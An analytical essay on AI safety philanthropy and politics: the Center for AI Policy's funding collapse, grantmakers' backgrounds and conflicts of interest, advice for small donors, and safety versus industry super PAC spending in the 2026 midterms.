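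Open Philanthropy's public statements are more general. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in 2024, sought to correct misconceptions about what its AI grantmakers funded, but this was months before CAIP's crisis. In another forum exchange, an Open Philanthropy staff member described its strategy as fairly favourable to advocacy and communications, and said the organisation had taken a while to find staff who could understand such opportunities and begin funding them. If so, a lack of suitable grantmakers partly explains the shortage of advocacy grants.

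A commenter argued that outsiders should be wary of a group that every major funder has turned down, because funders often have private information and little reason to publish criticism. In the commenter's view, a donor should fund such a group only with a good idea of why the funders declined, or with independent knowledge of the group.

The refusals are stronger evidence against CAIP if the funders reached them independently. Suppose a donor initially thinks CAIP has a 50 percent chance of being a good investment, and that each funder declines 50 percent of good groups and 80 percent of bad ones. After seven independent refusals, the chance that CAIP is good falls to less than 4 percent. If all seven funders relied on the same critic, their refusals count as one, and the chance is still 38 percent. Green-Lowe reported that funders had listened to third parties, so some overlap in their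 sources is likely, but nobody has said how much.

Another commenter wished donors would publish their reasons, even in a sentence or two. The commenter also complained that CAIP's achievements were hard to verify and that few of its staff had ever posted on the movement's forums. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP had published a newsletter and an annual report, and would gladly have taken donors to its meetings. He had also sent the commenter a 15-page estimate of how far CAIP had reduced the risk of extinction. He conceded that CAIP should perhaps have started writing for the forums sooner.

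### After the closure

The former employee put together a package of CAIP's internal documents to help someone start a "CAIP 2.0", which would speak openly about catastrophic risk and promote a strong federal bill. Several people in the field were excited by the idea. In 2025, the AI Policy Network was already lobbying Congress about the national security risks of advanced AI, PauseAI US was asking for a global treaty, and the Secure AI Project was promoting state laws. To the former employee's knowledge, none of them was developing a comprehensive federal bill like CAIP's.

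In August 2026 the Center for AI Policy still said it was out of funding, but two of its projects had survived. One trains and supports young AI safety advocates around the country. The other offers confidential comments on draft legislation, with help from volunteer experts.

After the layoffs, CAIP estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000 in total. A new group could use CAIP's model bill immediately, but building relationships would take longer. Green-Lowe thought lobbying worked best when the same people kept at it for several years, and most of CAIP's staff had lost their jobs.

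## Who judges the applications

Green-Lowe blamed CAIP's rejections partly on the grantmakers. He argued that grantmakers who have spent their careers on research understand a research proposal better than a lobbying campaign, so they tend to fund research. Other critics suspect that funders' ties to AI companies make them reluctant to support anyone who puts pressure on those companies.

### What grantmakers know about policy

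Complaints about grantmakers' backgrounds go back at least to 2022. A commenter on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* pointed out that all four of the fund's managers had degrees in computer science and none had policy experience. The commenter added that neither of Open Philanthropy's two AI governance staff had worked in government or for a policy organisation.

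However, the fund's website was out of date. Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and election campaigns, had already joined as a manager. The commenter welcomed the news.

Another manager replied that the complaint rested on three doubtful assumptions: that you can tell much about someone's background from their first degree, that people from policy are keener on policy projects, and that being keener would be an improvement. This manager had done more forecasting than the others but didn't seem any more optimistic about forecasting grants. The commenter accepted that degrees are a poor guide, but thought people who choose to work in policy usually believe it can achieve something.

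The fund's practice somewhat supports the manager's second doubt, since the outside advisers whose objections usually ended a policy application worked in policy themselves. But a grantmaker with policy experience could be useful by choosing better projects, even without approving more. One person can't cover the whole subject, though. Another commenter noted that someone who knows Congress may be unable to judge a plan aimed at a federal agency or a foreign government.

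### Green-Lowe's survey

In 2025 Green-Lowe used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to count the advocacy experts on the staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. To qualify, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. He gave half credit to doubtful cases and 15 percent to people with about a year of internships or side projects.

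| Background | People | Counted as advocacy experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubtful cases | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. The ratio depends heavily on the five doubtful cases, which included jobs Longview hadn't filled yet. It falls to 2.2 if all five are advocates and rises to 8.6 if all five are researchers. Green-Lowe also left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. Where he couldn't tell who handled governance grants, he counted everyone who seemed to evaluate grants.

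He left out funders' outside advisers too, because he thought they had too little influence to correct the imbalance. Based on private conversations, he believed that many were junior people, such as first-time congressional fellows. Grantmakers also didn't have to record why they ignored an adviser.

Green-Lowe noticed that his ratio was close to that of researchers to advocates in the whole field, and concluded that researchers were probably funding people like themselves. But hiring could also explain the match, because a field with few advocates has few to hire as grantmakers, and a funder that already preferred research would tend to hire researchers. A better test would compare what managers with and without policy experience at the same fund recommend on similar applications.

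Hiring can change the ratio quickly because perhaps only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Two more experienced advocates would have cut Green-Lowe's ratio from 3.8 to 2.7. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced advocate in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP. Longview was advertising for a policy specialist that June.

### Scores and reasons

Green-Lowe also wanted funders to publish how they score applications. He had spent five years helping to run grant rounds for homelessness services, in which a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. The LTFF's managers also rated applications, from −5 to +5, but the fund had no written guide to what earned each score. It approved applications whose average rating passed a threshold, which was at one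 point 2.9.

Open Philanthropy's rejection of CAIP came closest to giving a reason. In its email, the funder praised CAIP's thinking on policy but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", and said its lobbying record wasn't strong enough for the especially high bar that 501(c)(4) groups had to meet. The funder gave no examples and didn't say where the bar was, which made it hard for CAIP to correct any political weakness.

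One grantmaker objected that advocates would try to inflate their scores, for instance by booking hundreds of meetings with unimportant aides. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total score if they explained why. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend at least $600,000 a year on designing and explaining such scores, which is small compared with the more than $100 million a year he said it gave to AI governance.

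Lobbying is harder to score than housing, where an inspector can count apartments, because nobody can measure how much a campaign raised a bill's chances. A precise score for advocacy might therefore reward activity rather than results. Requiring reviewers to write a sentence or two on each published criterion would avoid that problem and still tell applicants what to fix.

### Would separate funds help?

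*The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* proposed separate funds in 2022, partly so that specialists would judge the applications. Its example was a study of whether reforming copyright and trade secret law would make AI more transparent in both common law and civil law countries. A technical grantmaker might find this baffling, though lawyers in the field consider it a major area of dispute. Rejections also rarely came with feedback, so applicants couldn't tell whether the funder disliked the proposal or the whole subject.

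A commenter replied that funders already had suitable people. Open Philanthropy had a specialist in AI governance, the LTFF's chair had a background in non-technical AI research, and the Future Fund's staff had backgrounds in philosophy, economics and law. The author accepted this and wondered whether talent was the main bottleneck after all. But the movement lost some of this expertise when the Future Fund collapsed later that year.

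The main danger of a separate fund is that it will pay for weak projects just to use up its budget. Suppose it has $10 million for policy but receives only $6 million of applications that meet the usual standard. The other $4 million must either wait or go to worse projects. If it instead receives $15 million of good applications, it must reject $5 million of them, even if technical grantmakers are funding weaker work.

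A funder can also use specialist judges without giving them a fixed budget, letting them recommend as many or as few grants as they like by the same standard as everyone else. But somebody then has to compare a lobbying campaign with a laboratory experiment, and that may be the same generalist whose judgement the essay questioned. A modest guaranteed budget would protect the specialists from a sceptical manager, and they wouldn't be forced to spend it if they could carry it over to the next year.

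### Three existing designs

Coefficient Giving tried something close to specialist judges without a quota. For its governance call, it set no minimum or maximum number of grants and promised to fund or recommend anything above the programme's bar. Law was one of the call's six subject areas, and applicants could propose work on liability, antitrust or the drafting of AI policies. Staff first looked at an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and plan for reducing risk. But none of the six areas was lobbying or public campaigning, so having specialists alone didn't open the call to advocacy.

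SFF relies on many recommenders instead of one team. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says this uses some very good judges efficiently, but is poorly suited to small grants and individuals. The recommenders may also be less independent than they appear. One told CAIP that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there.

EA Funds created the Transformative AI Fund instead of giving the LTFF a new team. The LTFF's managers had decided to step back, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they didn't want to hand over money that donors had entrusted to them personally. The new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and once worked in venture capital. Loïc Watine, who directs EA Funds, has 16 years of experience in nonprofits, including running research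 and policy teams at Innovations for Poverty Action. Neither man's published biography mentions lobbying.

| | SFF | Coefficient Giving's governance call | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Part-time recommenders, twelve in 2025 | Governance staff, sometimes with outside advisers | Small full-time team |
| Best suited to | Organisations | First grants of $200,000 to $2M a year | New projects needing less than $150,000 |
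| Applications | In rounds | Closed | Always open |
| Explanation | Anonymous comments and one round of questions | Usually none at the first stage | Quarterly public reports planned |

The Transformative AI Fund had only about $1 million at launch. A new policy group could use a grant from the fund to run a pilot and then apply to SFF or Coefficient Giving, but the group would still need a later funder willing to pay for advocacy.

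### Ties to AI companies

The clearest financial and family ties are to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. He also served as a nonvoting observer on its board, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to use any large return for philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They own no stake in OpenAI, although their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

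Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Transformer reported this in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. SFF is also tied to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn's early investment in the company.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander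 Berger, added that the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient.

That answers the charge of personal enrichment, but a charity can also have a financial interest in a company's success. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, 0.8 percent would be worth $12 billion. A law that cut the company's value by 10 percent could cost the couple's philanthropy up to $1.2 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety that year.

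Most of the laws discussed so far wouldn't come close to doing that, and Anthropic supported SB 53. So the conflict of interest is a reason to expect funders to prefer mild laws that the company accepts, rather than to oppose all regulation.

Advocacy groups without any current tie may also soften their criticism, without any donor asking them to, if they hope for money from the AI companies' listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan (2026) also links the next wave of safety money to the companies' listings in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

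### Sincere motives and possible bias

The funders' own statements are good evidence that they sincerely worry about AI. Muehlhauser wrote that since 2010 he had thought building superintelligence under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He wanted people who were even more certain to argue their case loudly. Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic, and AI generally, are advancing too fast for society to control. Tuna compares AI with nuclear power, where she thinks better early regulation could have prevented both the accidents and the stifling rules that followed.

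When some people doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticised AI companies, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues collected examples. The list mistakenly included two writers from Future Perfect, a publication Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. It was also a convenience sample, so it shows that such criticism happened but not how common it was.

Sincerity doesn't rule out bias. Someone who invested in Anthropic because they thought it would be safer than its rivals may honestly believe that it needs less outside pressure. The best test would be whether groups that criticise Anthropic, or support bills it opposes, get grants as often as similar groups that criticise OpenAI. As Stan notes, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. But Moskovitz and Tuna have no stake in OpenAI, so we would expect this grant whether or not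 their investments bias their funding.

Timing could also help show whether financial interests affect funding decisions. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. If they do, support for the company's critics should have weakened over that period at funders with a stake in Anthropic, but not at funders without one. Comparing how the two kinds of funder judged the same applications would also show whether they reject the same groups, but funders publish too little about their rejections for outsiders to do this.

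Recusal can deal with only some of these conflicts. An LTFF manager said that managers would definitely recuse themselves from decisions about romantic partners, probably do the same for close friends, and only disclose most other relationships. A grantmaker married to an applicant can leave the decision to a colleague, but recusal doesn't help a donor whose foundation owns the shares, because every grant comes from the same fortune.

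### What small donors can do

Smaller donors can support projects that large funders won't or can't. After serving as a recommender for SFF, Benjamin Todd (2024) described several such gaps in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. It also didn't fully fund think tanks outside the United States that wanted to avoid the appearance of American influence. As a foundation, it couldn't give to political campaigns.

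Todd guessed that organisations in these gaps could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's round. If so, $10,000 for a group that just missed SFF's bar would have done as much good as $15,000 to $30,000 for one that just cleared Good Ventures' bar. Muehlhauser disputed part of this, saying that his team had searched for right-of-centre policy projects for years and that promising proposals were scarcer than the money to fund them.

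Todd also thought that Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, or grants that needed a quick decision. He suggested that small donors act as "angel donors", who find a promising group early and pass it on to a large funder once it has some results. Donors outside the United States could look for governance groups in their own countries. His examples included CLTR, a think tank in Britain, and CeSIA, which was trying to build the field in France.

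He expected larger donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. Total funding has grown greatly, but small donors now have fewer funds to choose from. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund's first $1 million would pay for only about 23 grants of the LTFF's average size, which was about $43,000. Giving What We Can, which assesses charity evaluators and funds, won't apply its old assessment of the LTFF to the new fund, because the team and scope have changed.

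Choosing projects independently takes work, so Green-Lowe suggested that medium-sized donors hire an analyst for about three months, at a cost of roughly $50,000. Green-Lowe thought this could start to make sense for someone with $100,000 to give if the analyst found grants twice as good. That donor would only break even, since the remaining $50,000 would do as much good as the original $100,000. A donor with $200,000 would do 50 percent more good, and several smaller donors could share the cost.

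Small donors may also do more good by giving before the new AI fortunes arrive. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman argued in December 2025 that a dollar given now is worth more if the same charities will soon receive much more money. This applies best to a new policy group that needs $20,000 to start this winter, because a large donation next year would come too late to pay for meetings the group needed to hold before a vote.

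Some of these donors have ties to AI companies. Richard Ngo commented under Todd's post that it had persuaded him to sell an extra $200,000 of his OpenAI shares so he could donate quickly. Selling shares before giving reduces a donor's stake in the company, while a donor who keeps them and gives a little each year still benefits when the price rises.

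## Election spending and the charge of undue influence

Before the 2026 midterms, some AI company employees sold shares and gave the money to political campaigns instead of charities. Effective altruists and other donors worried about AI also gave to campaigns. Critics accuse these donors of distorting elections, hiding behind groups that don't name their funders, and turning AI safety into a partisan cause.

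### From Carrick Flynn to Public First

Carrick Flynn, a researcher, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, mainly on preventing pandemics. Ian David Moss had thought the campaign very risky. A super PAC funded largely by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, who came second in the Democratic primary with about 18 percent of the vote, half the winner's share. Because the race involved one rich donor and one unknown candidate, it is limited evidence of what a broader effort could achieve.

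The AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 for the 2026 midterms. It backs candidates who favour light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave it a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A rival network, Public First, launched months later to counter it, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

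Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group at the centre of this rival network, doesn't have to name its donors. It works with three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group claimed in June 2026 to have raised more than $80 million. If the claim is right, at least three-quarters of the money came from donors other than Anthropic, which had given $20 million by then.

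### Anthropic, its staff and other safety donors

Anthropic, AI safety donors and effective altruists overlap, but they give different kinds of money under different rules. News reports often treat them as one group.

In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The announcement didn't mention any restriction on using the money in elections, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the group as backing congressional candidates. When the company gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence a federal, state or local election.

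A gift for one purpose can free up money for another, so the restriction matters less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can move its own $10 million from education to elections, and both budgets double. The gift also makes it easier to obey the rule that election work can't be a 501(c)(4) group's primary activity. Only Public First Action's internal budgets could show whether it did anything like this.

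Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Reports disagree about how much his employees added. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* puts it at $2.15 million, citing The Hill. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives just over $2.2 million for Amodei and five employees together, which would make the employees' share about $1.2 million. The lower figure seems more likely, since someone could easily have mistaken the combined total for the employees' share.

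Employees also gave directly to candidates. Anthropic's staff had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI's staff had given more than $300,000. Most of Anthropic's donors gave the legal maximum or close to it. They gave the most to Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and received more than $110,000. A campaign can spend these donations on its own staff and rallies, whereas a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs.

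Transformer suggests that effective altruism may partly explain the scale of this giving, but it doesn't estimate how many donors belong to the movement. Some clearly do. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, gave to candidates in both parties. Employees of Coefficient Giving also donated as individuals to Bores or Wiener.

Other supporters of regulation have little to do with effective altruism. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers back, had raised $11.7 million by October. Gage (2026) classifies the group as populist in *The AI factions* and lists it separately from the AI safety groups. Counting its money with Public First's as "effective altruist spending" would overstate the movement's role.

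### Which side spent more?

Every published count shows that groups that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's AI groups, though the totals differ. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites figures from CNBC, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main networks.

| Source | For light regulation | For stricter rules | What it covers |
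|---|---|---|---|
| UA.News | $34M | $39M | Federal races, to 20 October |
| Gage | $27.9M | $44.4M | AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November; the second figure includes populist groups |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54M | More than $63M | Leading the Future and Public First; the second figure is Public First's own |

The last row is probably higher because it includes costs other than advertisements in federal races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The sums should become clearer after super PACs file their post-election reports, due on 3 December.

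The safety groups' lead is surprising because Leading the Future seemed so well funded. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, shows $80.8 million for Leading the Future's super PACs. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", so part of the gap may be money that donors had pledged but not given. Brockman and his wife withdrew a second pledge of $25 million.

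This was also a small part of what technology investors spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to politics over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. Safety donors outspent their opponents in a contest specifically about AI, but not in American politics as a whole or in lobbying, where the industry spent far more in 2025.

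### What the results can show

Democrats won control of Congress in November. NDTV Profit reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed had won, compared with 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed. Two of Leading the Future's races had not been called at the time.

These records provide almost no evidence about influence, because Leading the Future backed so many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 30 percent chance. It should expect about 42 winners even if its money has no effect. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. White (2026) concludes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing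 candidates.

The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side lost. If candidates lost whichever AI group supported them, the national swing to the Democrats explains the losses better than the advertisements do.

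Anger about data centres had its own effect on the elections. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. All 11 candidates opposed by two populist groups, including the Guardrails Alliance, lost, but the industry's unpopularity and a Democratic wave made them easier to defeat. One of the 11, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the wave doesn't explain his defeat.

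Primaries are a better test, since voters can't simply follow their party, and they are where the networks spent most of their money. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Bores, in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Although Public First spent more, Bores lost by 39 percent to 35 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore defeated a prominent critic without gaining an ally.

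Public First had more success elsewhere. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with its help. It spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. The money could most plausibly have changed the result in her race. Electing Wiener could be more valuable, because he has already written an AI safety law and got it through a legislature.

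The spending may have affected donors more than voters. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees protested Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he abandoned his second gift. The investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the main super PAC had received no new donations in the third quarter.

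Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their vote on AI policy. Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help and then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Safety groups have no reason to expect more loyalty from the candidates they help.

### Do wealthy donors distort democracy?

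A super PAC lets a few people spend as much on an election as thousands of ordinary donors. The watchdog Public Citizen calls the AI and crypto industries' committees "corporate supremacist" because they amass huge funds to punish candidates who oppose the rules an industry wants. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) argues that letting companies fund politics is dangerous when they want to shape their own regulation. This criticism applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Critics say Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors, which the company denies, according to *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (PYMNTS, 2026).

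Safety donors reply that they are defending candidates from money that was already in the elections. Eliosoff told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he feared a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry made most candidates afraid to oppose it. If a politician expects $8 million in attack ads for supporting an AI law, a credible promise of help could keep them from dropping the issue.

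This is a good reason for safety groups to match the industry's spending, but not to spend much more. In New York, Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one. Its organisers could answer that they were preparing for the $140 million Leading the Future claimed to have, not the much smaller amount it spent. That was reasonable early in the year but less so in the autumn, when Leading the Future was spending modestly and mostly on safe seats.

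Donors can also argue that the public agrees with them. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 percent wanted development to continue. But voters who want rules may not want the ones Public First supports, since many were worried about jobs or a data centre near their homes, while many of the donors were thinking of human extinction. Public support for a cause also doesn't entitle a few rich people to choose which of its supporters get elected.

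Direct gifts to candidates are less of a problem, because the law limits how much one person can give each candidate. Still, Anthropic's donors had given an average of more than $12,500 each by the end of March, which few voters could afford. A donor who takes the objection seriously could stick to direct gifts, or support advocacy between elections, when officials can at least hear the other side before they decide.

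### Undisclosed donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing who gave it. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor at the time, and had given on the condition that its money not pay for election work. If the group kept to that condition, the $5.5 million must have come from other donors.

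Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". That is true, but it is a weak defence for people who want AI companies to do more than the standard. A better reply is that a company's safety report helps outsiders detect a dangerous model, while a list of donors helps voters detect corruption, and someone can consistently think the first kind of transparency is more urgent.

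Donors may also fear retaliation. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics and the government's attacks on effective altruism make that fear easier to understand. But a donor who needs privacy can fund research or public education instead of election spending. Public First Action could pay for election spending only with money from donors who agree to be named, without any change in the law.

Leading the Future was more open about its donors. According to Transformer, its super PACs disclosed all their donors, although it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that doesn't disclose its own. It may have been less open about its spending. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the centre's May complaint to the FEC, which alleges that two of the network's super PACs hid their real suppliers behind shell companies.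 This remains an allegation, and even if it is true, voters still don't know who the donors behind Public First's $5.5 million are.

### Does visible money provoke opposition?

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects employees of AI companies to put a lot of money into politics after their companies go public. He thinks political spending can help AI safety, but that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" unites opponents and makes politicians suspicious. Only a few advocacy groups can absorb so much money, and he thinks they have mostly committed to the same strategy.

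Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published as a draft in 2026. It would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, rejected the deal and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears other politicians will conclude that if they compromise on AI safety, the people they wanted to help will attack them.

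He admits that he liked the draft and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. The groups that opposed it were betting that public concern would grow and lead to a better offer later. The election makes that bet look better than it did in the summer, but a federal law still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate. Because opponents can block a bill more easily than supporters can pass one, a group that turns down a moderate law could end up with no law at all.

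Leicht recommends a wider range of organisations, so that donors with different views can support different kinds of politicians. Public First Action has already tried to broaden its appeal with a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. But that project belongs to the existing network, and if the network's leaders have misjudged what Congress will accept, the mistake could affect their work with both parties. Independent groups would reduce this risk, though they might also attack each other's compromises.

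The clearest evidence for Leicht's mechanism comes from the industry's spending. Leading the Future's highly visible campaign against Bores brought him new donors and caused a revolt at OpenAI. Bores's opponents also criticized the safety money, accusing him of being beholden to billionaires. Visible spending is probably riskier for an unpopular industry than for its critics, but the critics also depend on a handful of very rich people and could lose their advantage if voters notice.

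### The charge of a coordinated network

The suspicion that effective altruists secretly steer AI policy is older than Public First. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to Horizon publicly. The funding doesn't show that anybody told the fellows what to recommend.

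But a funder can have influence without giving orders. If a programme mainly attracts people who already worry about AI catastrophes, its fellows may draw attention to those risks and away from others. In Horizon's defence, scientific societies have long sponsored congressional fellows, and each office supervises the fellows it accepts. The fairest remedy is for offices to disclose who pays their fellows' salaries, so that others can take that into account.

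The attacks became much harsher in September 2026. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the Pentagon official Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini also reports that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries led to laws. The movement is a convenient target because about 70 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists were left-leaning. The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public, since 63 percent of Americans in a later Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

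In October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had used OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down. As evidence, it cited a sequence of events: bills in Congress, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, an independent report on the attack, the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. The article linked people involved in each event to effective altruism through former jobs, grants, forum accounts and romantic relationships.

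Some funding links are well documented. They include grants to Encode, which supported the open letter, and Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack. These links are relevant to judging the investigation.

Other claims are wrong or doubtful. The article describes Public First as primarily funded by Anthropic, which doesn't match the June figures. It presents Jaan Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several founders and a board member. It also doesn't mention that the institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism. Finally, it reports that two congressmen took donations "from Anthropic". Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress, so this money must have come from employees or from the political committee they fund.

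Even accurate links are poor evidence of a plot when a field is this small. Suppose that half of the prominent people in AI safety have some tie to effective altruism, and that a reporter checks five people at each of four organisations. The chance of finding at least one tie at all four is 88 percent, even if the organisations have had no contact with each other. The article's method could also connect the newspaper to Leading the Future. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir, the latter with Joe Lonsdale, who has given money to the industry's network. These ties don't show that the industry had any part in the article.

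The strongest evidence concerns Coxon. According to the Review, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, and a lawyer for Encode was among the first to share the announcement. If the times are right, Coxon had arranged his publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, and may have told allies that he was about to resign. This falls far short of showing that a network planned his resignation, the congressional bills and Amodei's essay together. The article doesn't cite any messages between the organisations or grants that required them to act, which would be much better evidence.

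Some coordination would be unsurprising and legitimate, since advocates routinely form coalitions, share drafts and plan press releases. The accusation becomes serious if people hid whom they were working for or misrepresented the danger. But OpenAI itself confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, and its response suggests it took the danger seriously.

### Did the spending make AI safety partisan?

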